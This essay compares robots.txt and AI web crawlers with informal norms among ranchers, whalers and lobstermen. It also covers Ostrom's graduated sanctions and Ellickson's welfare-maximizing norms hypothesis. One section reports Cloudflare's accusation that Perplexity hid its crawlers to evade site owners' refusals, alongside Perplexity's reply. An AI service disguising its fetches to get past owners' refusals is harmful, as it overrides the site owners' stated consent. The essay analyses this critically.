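A public website resembles open range because its server sends pages to whoever requests them. Many of the requests come from crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. An owner who wants crawlers to stay out of some pages can put a text file called robots.txt at the top of the site. The line "User-agent: *" applies to every crawler, and "Disallow: /tmp/" is a request not to fetch any address that begins with /tmp/. The owner can also name a single crawler, or refuse the whole site with "Disallow: /". Like Charles Johnston, who put a range notice in the *Glendive Times*, the owner announces a claim and has to hope that others respect it.

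### A consensus on a mailing list

Martijn Koster drew up the robots.txt rules after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). The original text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), lists other complaints: crawlers fetched the same files repeatedly, and some set off scripts that recorded votes. It records a consensus, dated 30 June 1994, between most of the people who wrote crawlers and others on a mailing list, and warns that the standard is "not enforced by anybody". Three days later Koster (1994) announced the standard to a wider audience and wrote that most crawlers already used it or would soon.

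For 28 years the rules had no official status, and developers interpreted them in slightly different ways. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. It states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". It advises site owners who need to control access to use real security measures, and warns that listing a page in the file tells everyone where it is. Crawlers should not rely on a copy of the file more than 24 hours old. If the server is down and they cannot reach the file, they must treat the whole site as closed.

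### Why search engines complied

Search engines lost very little by complying at first, because site owners often closed off pages that no search engine wanted. One example in the 1994 text is a map section that generated endless web addresses, where a crawler would only have wasted time.

Search engines also had something to lose. They had to return regularly to keep their indexes current, their crawlers identified themselves by recognisable names, and they sent visitors to the sites they read. *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post by Lee and Becker for the internet company Cloudflare, summarises the deal that lasted 30 years as "we crawl you, and you get referrals".

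Suppose that the open part of a site is worth 10 a month to a search engine and the closed part is worth 1. In the repeated game, an engine that complies gets R = 10, one that ignores the file gets T = 11, and one that the owner has shut out gets P = 0. The threshold for d is (11 − 10)/(11 − 0), or about 0.09, so even a search engine that gives little weight to future months should comply. This calculation is a reconstruction. All these conditions held at the same time for most of the web's history, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

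### What AI crawlers changed

Companies that build AI models use some crawlers to collect training data and others to fetch pages for answering users' questions. Neither kind sends many visitors back to the sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports Cloudflare's figures for mid-2025, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. At those rates, 10,000 fetched pages would bring a site about 700 visitors from Google, six from OpenAI and, on average, fewer than one from Anthropic.

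The gap has since narrowed. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *terms.txt* that by July 2026 Anthropic's ratio had fallen below 2,000, as the company split its traffic among crawlers with separate purposes. OpenAI's was in the high hundreds and Google's near five. These figures are rough because visits from phone apps often don't show where they came from, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells tools for blocking crawlers. But missing app visits can't easily explain a gap of several hundred to one.

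Owners also lost much of their power to retaliate. If an owner shuts out a search engine, its index soon goes out of date, but a model keeps what it learned from the pages. A complete ban on a training crawler makes the problem worse. The crawler's operator then gets R = 0 by complying, perhaps T = 10 by ignoring the file, and P = 0 after a block. This puts the threshold at 1, so the threat of a block cannot deter the operator, however long it expects to go on crawling. The operator may still want pages that the site publishes later, but it can only get them by ignoring the file again.

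Crawlers also became harder to identify. They choose their own names, so a server cannot tell from the name alone who sent a request. Even when the name is accurate, the site owner may not know what the crawler is for. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI products, and Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's estimate that Google supplies about 88 per cent of referral traffic. Shasta ranchers stayed considerate because they dealt with each other on several matters and both sides needed each other. The link between search and AI mostly strengthens Google, because an owner who refuses the AI use also gives up the search visitors.

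### How many crawlers comply

The most detailed test of compliance comes from Duke University. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 130 self-declared crawlers on 36 websites over 40 days. They also tested four versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. The first was the site's usual permissive file, and the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages. For most crawlers, the third opened only one section of the site and the fourth closed all of it.

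The researchers scored each crawler by the share of its requests that fitted the rule. Under the full ban, a crawler could still fetch robots.txt itself, so one that fetched it twice and also took eight other pages scored 20 per cent. These are the scores for some of the AI crawlers, with the average across all types of crawler:

| Crawler (operator) | Promised to comply? | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
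|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average of all types | | 62% | 31% | 26% |

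Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter. That holds on average, but not for several of the best-known AI crawlers, which stayed out when robots.txt closed the whole site. The scores for the 30-second wait also overstate some crawlers' compliance, because those crawlers were already that slow before the file requested it.

Some crawlers may have appeared to disobey because they had not yet read the new rules. Of the 47 crawlers in the full-ban test, 15 never fetched the file during those two weeks. Some of the apparent disobedience may also have come from other programs using a known crawler's name. The test covered only one university site, which exempted Googlebot, Bing's crawler and six others from the two strictest versions. Search engine crawlers as a group scored only 19 per cent under the full ban, but that is weak evidence about whether Google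 would have kept out.

An earlier study, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that six AI crawlers that had promised to comply did so, while Bytespider, which had made no promise, did not. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes one study that found moderate compliance by AI crawlers and another that found general compliance by the major ones. Promises are a useful guide, though Applebot and several crawlers outside the AI industry broke theirs. Programs that run a browser without a screen, most of which don't give a crawler's name, complied least, with only 1 per cent of their requests complying with the full ban.

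### Owners close their sites

Many AI crawlers were complying, but site owners were asking more AI crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the share of web pages closed to Google's search crawler stayed stable from 2023 to 2025, while the share closed to GPTBot rose after OpenAI announced it in the summer of 2023. Owners were more lenient with crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question, and only 6 to 6.5 per cent of websites refused the ones run by Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic.

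News publishers have been much stricter. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) used archived robots.txt files and found that roughly 75 per cent of the publishers in its sample had refused an OpenAI crawler at some point. This is unsurprising, since publishers depend on visitors and have a lot of text.

The bans also blocked crawlers that had done nothing to provoke them. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 domains whose text appears in three widely used training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from the most actively maintained domains that was covered by bans on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than a quarter. Robots.txt cannot distinguish between purposes for crawling, so publishers who wanted to stop commercial training often shut out archives and academic researchers as well. A range closure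 aimed at Frank Ellis would likewise have affected ranchers who had done nothing to provoke it.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

More than 20 per cent of web domains use Cloudflare's network, which passes traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity, an AI company whose service answers questions by reading web pages, could still read their sites after they had refused its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them. On 4 August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, accused the company of concealing its crawlers to get past site owners' refusals.

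To test whether Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers from them and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers described what was on the pages. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling when robots.txt disallowed it. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's undeclared crawlers made 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million from its declared ones.

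A Perplexity spokesman called the post a "sales pitch" and said that the screenshots showed no access to content, according to Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules*. Perplexity's longer reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), argued that Cloudflare had misunderstood the company's service. It said that a crawler copies millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked for them, whereas Perplexity's assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question and neither stores the page nor trains on it. Perplexity compared this with Google, which also ignores robots.txt for some user-triggered fetches. It said that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, an outside browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

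If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare overstated the undeclared traffic by a factor of at least 66. But that does not explain how Perplexity's service got information about what was on the test sites. The blog Daring Fireball (2025) objected that Perplexity's reply did not address the charge of disguise. The argument about users could justify reading a closed page, but not hiding who is reading it. However, Cloudflare was the only party that could see the traffic, it sells protection against crawlers, and Perplexity complained that Cloudflare would not explain its methods. The test is good evidence that Perplexity read closed pages, but the evidence on how much of the hidden traffic was Perplexity's is weaker.

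The underlying disagreement was about what the custom covers. A year earlier, Kozak (2024) had suggested in *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* that a dispute involving Perplexity might depend on the meaning of "crawler". The 1994 text describes robots as programs that go through many pages by following links, so Perplexity had a fair argument that it did not cover an assistant fetching one page for one person. That argument is poor under the 2022 standard, which calls crawlers "automated clients", a term broad enough to include the assistant. OpenAI's assistant, which does much the same job, kept out.

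### Delisting, charging and checking identity

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified crawlers and began blocking the undeclared traffic for its customers. A single website could not have punished Perplexity nearly as severely. Suppose nine sites welcome a crawler and a tenth refuses it, and each site is worth 10 to the crawler's operator. If the operator loses access to all ten by breaking the tenth site's rule, then R = 90, T = 100 and P = 0, and the threshold drops from 1 to 0.1. The cattlemen's associations used the roundup in the same way, to make a dispute with one member a dispute with all of them. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status "a deterrent with teeth". The penalty deters only operators whose crawlers Cloudflare can recognise, and it gives one company a great deal of power over who may read the web.

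Cloudflare is also using that power to change the default. It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with advertisements, for sites newly joining its network. It would still allow search crawlers. A crawler that combines search with training would count as both, so customers who block training would also block Googlebot unless they opted out. Cloudflare is trying to make Google separate the two uses, and is asking owners to risk their search traffic in the meantime.

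Other owners would rather sell access. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets a site charge crawlers for each page. A year later it started moving towards paying publishers when their work appears in an AI answer. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) explains that it did so because an operator can use an article a thousand times after crawling it once. Some owners have sued over automated access instead.

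Charging or punishing crawlers requires a reliable way to identify them. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator publishes a cryptographic key on its own website and signs each request, so a server can check the signature. ChatGPT's agent was signing its requests by August 2025. Chowdhury proposes to build on this with a file called terms.txt, in which a site owner could set separate terms for search, training, research and archiving. The price in his sample file is 0.2 cents for each page taken for training, so a crawler that read 10,000 pages would owe $20. In his tests, the checks added less than a millisecond to each request.

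A signature shows who made a promise about how they would use a page, but not whether they kept it. The scheme also can't force anyone to sign, though Chowdhury says operators will if only signed requests can access paid or subscriber content. He adds that the EU's AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable reservations of rights, which gives some legal force to what began as a request.

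### The search for a new consensus

Since 2025 an IETF working group has been trying to extend robots.txt so that site owners can state preferences about AI. Its charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, covers a shared vocabulary for these preferences and a way to attach them to web content. The group is not building a way to enforce them.

The IETF group has struggled even to agree on a vocabulary. Open Future (2026), a think tank that followed the talks, reports that members seemed close to agreement after a meeting in London in 2025 but could not reconcile their positions on a broad category for AI use, separate from training. A final call for objections produced no consensus. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) reports that members met in Zürich that October and discussed sorting preferences by what a system produces instead of what goes into it. Notes of a later IETF session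 describe the group as "back to square one". By March 2026 its chairs wanted to cut the most disputed terms and agree on a minimum first.

*AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a notice in its August 2026 draft that it did not reflect the group's consensus. Work on identifying crawlers has gone faster, and on 1 September another IETF group adopted Web Bot Auth as a draft standard. Koster's mailing list had an easier task in 1994, since it only had to agree on how to ask a crawler to keep out. The vocabulary group has to separate search from AI answers while search engines are combining them.

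## Why penalties start small and rise

Lobstermen and Shasta County landowners had more steps to choose from than a website owner, who has few options between asking a crawler to stay out and blocking it.

| Case | Who punishes | First step | Last step | Legal? | Cost to the punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shasta County | The victim, helped by gossip | Telephone call | Killing the animal or, rarely, a lawsuit | Killing livestock is a crime | Minutes at first, later a possible prosecution or countersuit |
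| Whalers | Captains on the spot | Claiming the whale in person | Lawsuit ashore | Yes | Hunting time, then legal fees |
| Maine lobstermen | The harbour gang | Note or hitch of line on a buoy | Cutting traps loose, sometimes setting a boat adrift | Only the mild steps | Their own traps, if the other side retaliates |
| Wyoming cattlemen | The association | Refusing a place in the roundup | Armed invasion in 1892 | Refusal yes, invasion no | Little for a refusal, a great deal for the invasion |
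| Websites | The owner, or Cloudflare for many owners | A line in robots.txt | Blocking the crawler | Yes | Search visitors, if the crawler also serves a search engine |

Penalties rose most gradually in Shasta County and Maine, where neighbours expected to deal with each other for years and often couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate intrusion. They were not really graduated in Wyoming or at sea. Losing access to the roundup could ruin a cattleman at once, and whalers seem to have had no settled order of steps.

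### Accidents, evidence and the size of a penalty

Many intrusions are accidents, and evidence is often poor. A farmer who finds his hay trampled may blame a neighbour's cattle when deer did it. If he has only telephoned to complain, he can apologise for the mistake, but if he has shot a steer, he has started a quarrel with someone he needs.

But a penalty also has to deter people who trespass on purpose. If G is the gain from trespassing, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty, a person who cares only about money will stay away when

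pF > G.

Suppose a rancher could put 20 cows and their calves on a neighbour's fenced pasture for a month. Such pasture cost about $10 a pair in 1982, so he would save $200. If the neighbour has a one-in-four chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $800. If the chance is nine in ten, about $222 is enough. (In the earlier lobster example, an intruder who lost his traps also lost the extra catch. Here the cattle have already eaten the grass.)

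Mistaken punishment weakens deterrence because a rancher who behaves may be punished anyway. If e is the chance that the neighbour punishes him even though he kept his herd at home, the penalty deters trespass only when (p − e)F > G. If p is one in four and trespassing gains him $200, a $1,000 penalty costs a trespasser $250 on average, which is enough to deter him when the neighbour makes no mistakes. If e is one in ten, trespassing adds only $150 to his expected penalties, so he trespasses. The neighbour would have to raise the penalty above $1,333 to deter him, and each mistake would then hurt an innocent rancher more.

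A mild first step avoids this problem because it produces evidence of whether the owner meant to trespass. Suppose that of every 100 owners whose cattle turn up in a neighbour's field, 90 had an accident and 10 did it on purpose. The victim telephones all of them. One in ten of the accidental trespassers then has another accident, while nine in ten of the deliberate ones do it again. The second round of trespasses therefore involves nine unlucky owners and nine deliberate trespassers. At the same rates, the third involves about one unlucky owner and eight deliberate trespassers.

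Suppose also that a harsh response to an honest neighbour costs the victim $1,000 in lost help. A mild response to a deliberate trespasser costs the victim $800, because the trespasser has a one-in-four chance of being caught each month and so will keep grazing the land for another four months on average.

| Trespass | Share that is deliberate | Average cost of a harsh response | Average cost of a mild response |
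|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $900 | $80 |
| Second | 50% | $500 | $400 |
| Third | 90% | $100 | $720 |

The victim does best to respond mildly to the first two trespasses and harshly to the third. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever accidents are common and rarely repeated. But if a single further trespass would cost $10,000, a mild response to the first would cost $1,000 on average, and the victim should respond harshly from the start.

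Leniency also depends on recognising repeat offenders. A brand identifies a steer's owner and painted colours identify a buoy's, but a web crawler can change its name and get only a first warning each time.

### Ostrom's principle

Ostrom (1990), a political scientist, made rising penalties one of the eight design principles in *Governing the Commons*. She compared groups that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations to find what their arrangements had in common. Her fifth principle is that people who break the rules are likely to face graduated sanctions from other users, or from officials who answer to the users. The sanctions depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

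In Japan, many villages that shared mountain land hired men to patrol it on horseback. A patrolman who caught a neighbour cutting plants before the official opening day could demand cash and sake, which the patrolmen kept. The offender also lost what he had cut and had to pay the village to get his equipment and horse back. Fines ranged from very low to very high, and in the worst cases the village shunned or banished the offender. One patrolman caught thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their crops. Their only penalty was a donation to the village school.

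In Castellón, Spain, farmers took turns using irrigation water, and surviving books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The authorised fines were high, but the guards usually collected only a few pennies, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared only once. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, and compares this with about 200 recorded thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, farmers stole on only about 3 per cent of their chances.

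A small fine could not by itself have deterred a farmer with a dying crop, because the water was worth more than the fine. Ostrom argues that such fines work because most people will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it. Even a fine of a few pennies reassures others that the guards catch cheats, and the offender loses some standing. A heavy fine on a usually honest farmer would cause resentment, and whoever imposes it might be in the same trouble next year.

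Enforcing the rules is a chore that benefits the whole group, so it helps if the people who do it also gain something themselves. In Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine. People who watch their neighbours also learn whether the neighbours are complying, which they need to know before deciding whether to comply themselves.

The Castellón books are better evidence that fines were low than that they rose. The amounts varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means, but Ostrom does not report that they increased for repeat offenders. She also drew the principle from arrangements that had lasted, and these alone cannot show whether penalties were different in arrangements that collapsed.

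Her cases include one where people did not rely on small penalties. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, a single farmer could have done great harm to the rest by breaking a dike, so all the adult men, including the guards, patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

### Graduated against fixed penalties

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them. A case counted in favour of a principle if the group followed it and managed its resource successfully, or did neither. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. That is encouraging, but the review compared groups that had graduated sanctions with groups that didn't, and the groups without them may not have had fixed fines either. Groups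 that design careful penalties may also be better organised in other ways.

The strongest evidence against the principle that penalties start small and rise comes from written rules. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) studied the rules of 24 long-lived commons, ten in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and seven in England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any penalty, compared with 79 per cent of the English ones. Graduated penalties were rare everywhere, at 7 per cent in the Netherlands, 1 per cent in Spain and none in England.

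The Dutch examples seem to fit Ostrom's principle. In 1621 the commoners of Exel set a fine of six stuivers for each sheep above a member's quota, and doubled it for a second offence. In Raalterwoold in 1806, people who collected manure on the common paid 2 guilders the first time, 6 the second and 12 each time after that. Under a 1704 rule there, a sworn officer who failed to report certain offences owed four times the offender's fine. On the common that used graduated penalties most, a quarter of those penalties were for urgent threats to crops and livestock, such as unburied carcasses and neglected fences.

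De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated penalties mattered less than Ostrom suggested. The Spanish commons they studied more often varied the fine with the circumstances or the offender's status. This shows that a common could last for centuries without a written scale of rising fines. It is weaker evidence about whether enforcement started mildly, because rule books don't record informal warnings. The Castellón guards had high fines on paper but collected very small ones, so a historian with only the rules would have thought them severe.

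Laboratory experiments can compare penalties while holding the rest of the setting constant. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants shared a resource and punished one another under either strict penalties or penalties that grew with the offender's record. The graduated penalties worked better in the long term, which makes sense because a record takes time to build up. *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer simulation in which graduated penalties also emerged when a simulated planner set the policy for agents sharing a resource.

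People may not scale their punishments unprompted, however. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports from the field that worse offences did not bring more altruistic punishment, which costs the punisher something and brings no material return. This finding concerns the severity of an offence, not its repetition, so it does not contradict the laboratory result, but it does suggest that graduated penalties may depend on an agreed scale or a remembered history.

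### Getting even

Shasta County had no written scale of penalties. Ellickson found that residents preferred a measured amount of self-help, "just enough to 'get even'", which meant bringing the mental account between two neighbours back into balance.

Getting even differs from compensation, which gives the victim back what he lost. The hay that Frank Ellis offered Larry Brennan would have been compensation. A farmer who shoots a trespassing steer gets even but doesn't recover the grass it ate. The two can overlap when a victim takes his payment himself, as when someone rustled Ellis's cattle and ate the beef.

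Getting even also differs from deterrence, which aims to prevent future trespasses. Suppose a rancher's cattle eat $40 worth of a neighbour's grass on each visit, and the neighbour finds out about one visit in four. Compensation for that visit is $40, and getting even means costing the rancher about $40 in some form, perhaps by leaving him to mend the shared fence alone. But deterring him would take a penalty of more than $160. If neighbours only ever got even, a calculating rancher would profit from trespassing, since he would pay for one visit and keep the grass from the other three.

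Getting even can therefore keep order only if neighbours notice most trespasses or something else discourages trespassing. Both were probably true in Shasta County, where cattle wore brands and most ranchers thought free grazing was wrong. Some residents went well beyond getting even by threatening to kill an animal that had eaten a few dollars' worth of grass. Such threats meet the deterrence condition, but the victim has to be willing to commit a crime.

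### Feuds and other costs of self-help

Getting even ends a dispute only if both sides agree on how much harm was done. Suppose each of two neighbours values the harm done to him at 25 per cent more than the other does, and repays it in full. An injury of $40 brings a reply of $50, then one of $62.50, and the tenth blow does $298 of damage. If each instead overlooks enough harm to make his reply a quarter smaller than the blow before it, the sixth blow is under $10 and the quarrel dies out. The custom of putting up with small losses may therefore keep quarrels from growing, as well as save neighbours the trouble of arguing.

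The economist Noussair and his co-authors ran an experiment in which players contributed to a common fund and could then punish one another and retaliate when punished. With five rounds of unrestricted punishment, players contributed less and ended up worse off than with one round, and worse off than if nobody had cooperated at all. Laboratory players can't appeal to a mutual friend or move house, so the result probably exaggerates the danger of retaliation among neighbours. The danger still seems real, given the families who stayed barely civil for 40 years over a pig.

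The person who punishes may also be at fault. In Castellón in 1486, one farmer accused others of theft five times, and others accused him 13 times. Ten of these 18 incidents were between members of two families. Doug Heinz likewise gave Ellis a reason to sue by keeping three of his cattle.

One remedy is to require the group to agree before anyone punishes. Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (2014). The rule stops an individual from punishing people who cooperate, but groups often failed to agree on any punishment. Players contributed less when a majority had to approve a punishment than when individuals could act alone, and less still when the vote had to be unanimous.

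Punishments that cover a whole area avoid private revenge but hurt bystanders, as the closure of the waters around Matinicus did.

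## Do such norms maximize welfare, and whose?

Penalties can sustain bad customs as well as good ones, so a custom's survival does not show that it benefits anyone. Ellickson nevertheless left Shasta County convinced that some groups' customs usually benefit their members, and he defended that view in much of his 1991 book.

### What Ellickson claimed

The book's welfare-maximizing norms hypothesis, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, is that members of a close-knit group develop and maintain norms that maximize "the aggregate welfare that members obtain in their workaday affairs with one another". The claim is limited to close-knit groups, to the total welfare of their members, and to the members' everyday dealings with each other.

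The group has to be close-knit, with power and information widely shared. Ellickson thought that rural Shasta County qualified, that a small remote island would qualify even more clearly, and that the customers of a singles bar at O'Hare Airport would not. Size does not matter in itself, and one person can belong to several such groups, such as those at work, at church and at home.

Only the members' welfare counts. A norm that brings them $10 and costs strangers $50 would still pass.

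The phrase "workaday affairs" excludes the basic rules against murder, theft and slavery, because people need those before they can trade at all. It also excludes charity. Ellickson borrowed Mitchell Polinsky's argument about law that taxes and welfare payments are usually the cheapest way to redistribute wealth, so other rules should aim to maximize the total. Ellickson therefore predicted that neighbours would not excuse a poor man from supervising his cattle, or expect a rich man to do more than his share of fencing. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten doubts that ordinary people reason like Polinsky, but thinks the pattern could arise anyway.

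A custom can raise total welfare but divide it unfairly. If it saves one rancher $600 a year and costs his neighbour $200, it raises the total by $400 and qualifies as welfare-maximizing even if the neighbour never gets anything back. Ellickson's total includes leisure, health, friendship and social standing as well as money. He values these at what they are worth to an ordinary member, because neighbours can't read one another's minds. A valuable crop therefore counts as a reason for extra care, but a sentimental attachment to a patch of grass does not. One rancher did feel more responsible for a fence beside alfalfa.

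Ellickson offered all this as a description of how groups behave. He was not recommending custom over law.

### Counting the costs of straying cattle

By Ellickson's definition, a norm maximizes welfare if it minimizes the sum of transaction costs and deadweight losses. Deadweight losses are the gains people miss when they fail to make a change that would leave them better off overall. Reducing one often raises the other. The best reward for a whaling crew, for example, would be a share of the whale equal to its share of the work, but nobody could measure those shares without an argument.

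Suppose that a rancher's cattle get into a neighbour's hay ten times a year and do $50 of damage each time. The rancher could prevent eight of the ten visits by checking his fence, at a cost of $100 a year. The neighbour could prevent the same eight by fencing the hay, at $300 a year. (All these figures are invented.)

If custom makes the owner pay for all damage, the rancher checks his fence, because $100 for checking plus $100 for the two remaining visits is less than $500. Each visit then takes a telephone call and a mental note, which cost $5. If custom leaves the loss with the victim, the neighbour builds a fence, because $300 for the fence plus $100 for the remaining visits is also less than $500. That wastes $200. The neighbour could have paid the rancher anything between $100 and $300 to check his fence, and both would have gained. A third norm makes the owner pay only if he was careless.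 The rancher checks his fence to be safe, but the two neighbours spend $30 arguing about each remaining visit.

| Norm | Precautions and remaining damage | Deadweight loss | Transaction costs | Total to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner answers for all damage | $200 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Owner answers only if careless | $200 | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Victim bears the loss | $400 | $200 | $0 | $200 |

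Ellickson used the same reasoning, without the figures, to explain why Shasta residents held owners responsible for their animals. That norm produces more debts than one that excuses careful owners, but neighbours who keep mental accounts can settle debts at almost no cost. If settling each debt cost $40, the total under the Shasta norm would be $80, and the norm excusing careful owners would have the lower total.

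He also predicted that the custom had been the reverse in the mid-nineteenth century, for much the same reason that he thought open-range law suited that period. If twenty owners' cattle could reach one field and each owner had to spend $100 to restrain them, the total would be $2,000, so a $600 fence around the field would be cheaper. European settlers in New Zealand and their Maori neighbours had opposite customs about whether to fence crops or restrain cattle, which fits his reasoning. Each custom may have been the cheaper one for the people who followed it, but showing this would take figures on each group's herds and fields.

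### What would refute the hypothesis

To refute the hypothesis, a critic would have to find a close-knit group that kept a norm although some other norm would clearly have left its members better off. The critic could identify the norm from what people do, what they punish and what they say is right. Whether the group is close-knit is also a matter of fact. Ellickson imagines three black and three white firefighters, from a union split along racial lines, adrift in a well-stocked lifeboat in the Pacific. They would become close-knit whatever they thought of each other, and he predicts that they would cooperate.

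Costs are harder to establish. Ellickson could not measure them, so he compared each norm with its rivals and pointed out the trouble they would cause. This invites circular reasoning, such as inferring from Shasta residents' tolerance of small trespasses that the trespasses do not bother them much, and then concluding that the tolerance maximizes welfare. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten admits to having done this, and suggests estimating costs from conduct that no norm governs, such as how much extra fence people choose to build. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* raises a similar worry about the mental accounts. If two neighbours' favours do not balance, a defender can always say that they will balance over a longer period, perhaps generations.

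The western cattle ranges are probably the hardest of the earlier cases to reconcile with the claim that such norms maximize welfare. The owners in a roundup district dealt with each other every year, and grazing was part of their everyday business. They knew that the range was overstocked, and it seems a limit on herds would have benefited them greatly, but they did not make one another sell cattle. A defender of the claim could reply that they had no lasting way to keep newcomers off federal land, so the grass they saved might have fed somebody else's herd. The trap limit on Monhegan fits that reply, because the islanders agreed on it when they had the surrounding water largely to themselves.

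Ellickson considered two studies of people who hardly seemed to cooperate. In one, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik of northern Uganda as indifferent to their children after infancy and amused by other people's pain. Ellickson answered that the Ik were starving at the time, so they had little prospect of continuing relationships to protect, which means a very low d in the repeated game. Yet the philosopher Peter Singer found in Turnbull's account that the Ik still kept pacts of mutual help and strictly forbade killing one another. The two responses are hard to reconcile, because Ellickson's explains why cooperation vanished and Singer's denies that it did.

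The second study was Edward Banfield's account of a poor village in southern Italy, where he thought each family pursued only its own short-run advantage. Ellickson pointed out that Banfield's villagers returned one another's favours. Banfield had discounted this because they did it out of self-interest, but that is the motive Ellickson would expect.

Harmful rituals are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Ellickson predicted that tribes would give up rain dances as they learned meteorology, and dangerous puberty rites as they learned medicine. But the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten mentions a tribe that cut a finger off each of a dead man's close female relatives, and asks what missing medical knowledge could make this seem worthwhile. Perhaps the women had too little power for the tribe to count as close-knit. If so, norms that hurt weaker members can't count against the hypothesis,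 because any such norm becomes evidence that the group was never close-knit.

The same reviewer reads the hypothesis as a claim about the direction in which norms move, which also lets a defender excuse any bad norm as one that has not caught up yet. Ellickson offers such a lag as one explanation for the lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk. He suggests that crews used to hunting sperm whales may have had trouble switching back to the fast-fish rule.

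### Where would good norms come from?

Ellickson had little to say about what would make norms improve. Caplan called this the book's only weakness, and David Friedman, then a fellow in law and economics at the University of Chicago, made the same complaint in Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*. Nobody designed the trespass customs of Shasta County, so Friedman thought evolution was the obvious explanation for why they work well. But if good norms spread only when one society conquers, absorbs or imitates another, the process should take centuries, and he believed that whalers had changed their rules much faster than that.

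His own conjecture was that norms compete within societies, among small and changing groups. A few people can be honest with one another and profit from it whatever everyone else does. Their group prospers and recruits members, other groups copy it, and groups with similar norms merge.

A simple calculation shows why small groups would help. Suppose that two ranchers each gain 3 from a dealing if both expect victims to fence cattle out, 5 if both expect owners to keep cattle in, and nothing if they disagree. When everybody follows the first custom, a rancher who switches alone loses 3 every time. If a share q of his dealings is with people who have already switched, he gains by joining them when

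5q > 3(1 − q), or q > 3/8.

A few scattered ranchers who switched to the better custom would soon give it up. But four ranchers in one valley who do half their business with each other could switch together and keep to it, and their neighbours might then follow. A district can keep the worse custom forever because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

Friedman offered no case of groups copying or merging in the way he conjectured, though the conjecture would explain a good deal if it were right. Later evidence also weakens his belief that whalers adapted quickly. Deal gives evidence that they had no settled rules, and the laboratory groups never replaced a rule that had stopped working.

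### Bad norms that last

Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, challenged the hypothesis more directly, arguing that close-knit groups will often have inefficient norms, ones that keep members from gaining all they could by acting together. He attributed these norms to unequal information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition.

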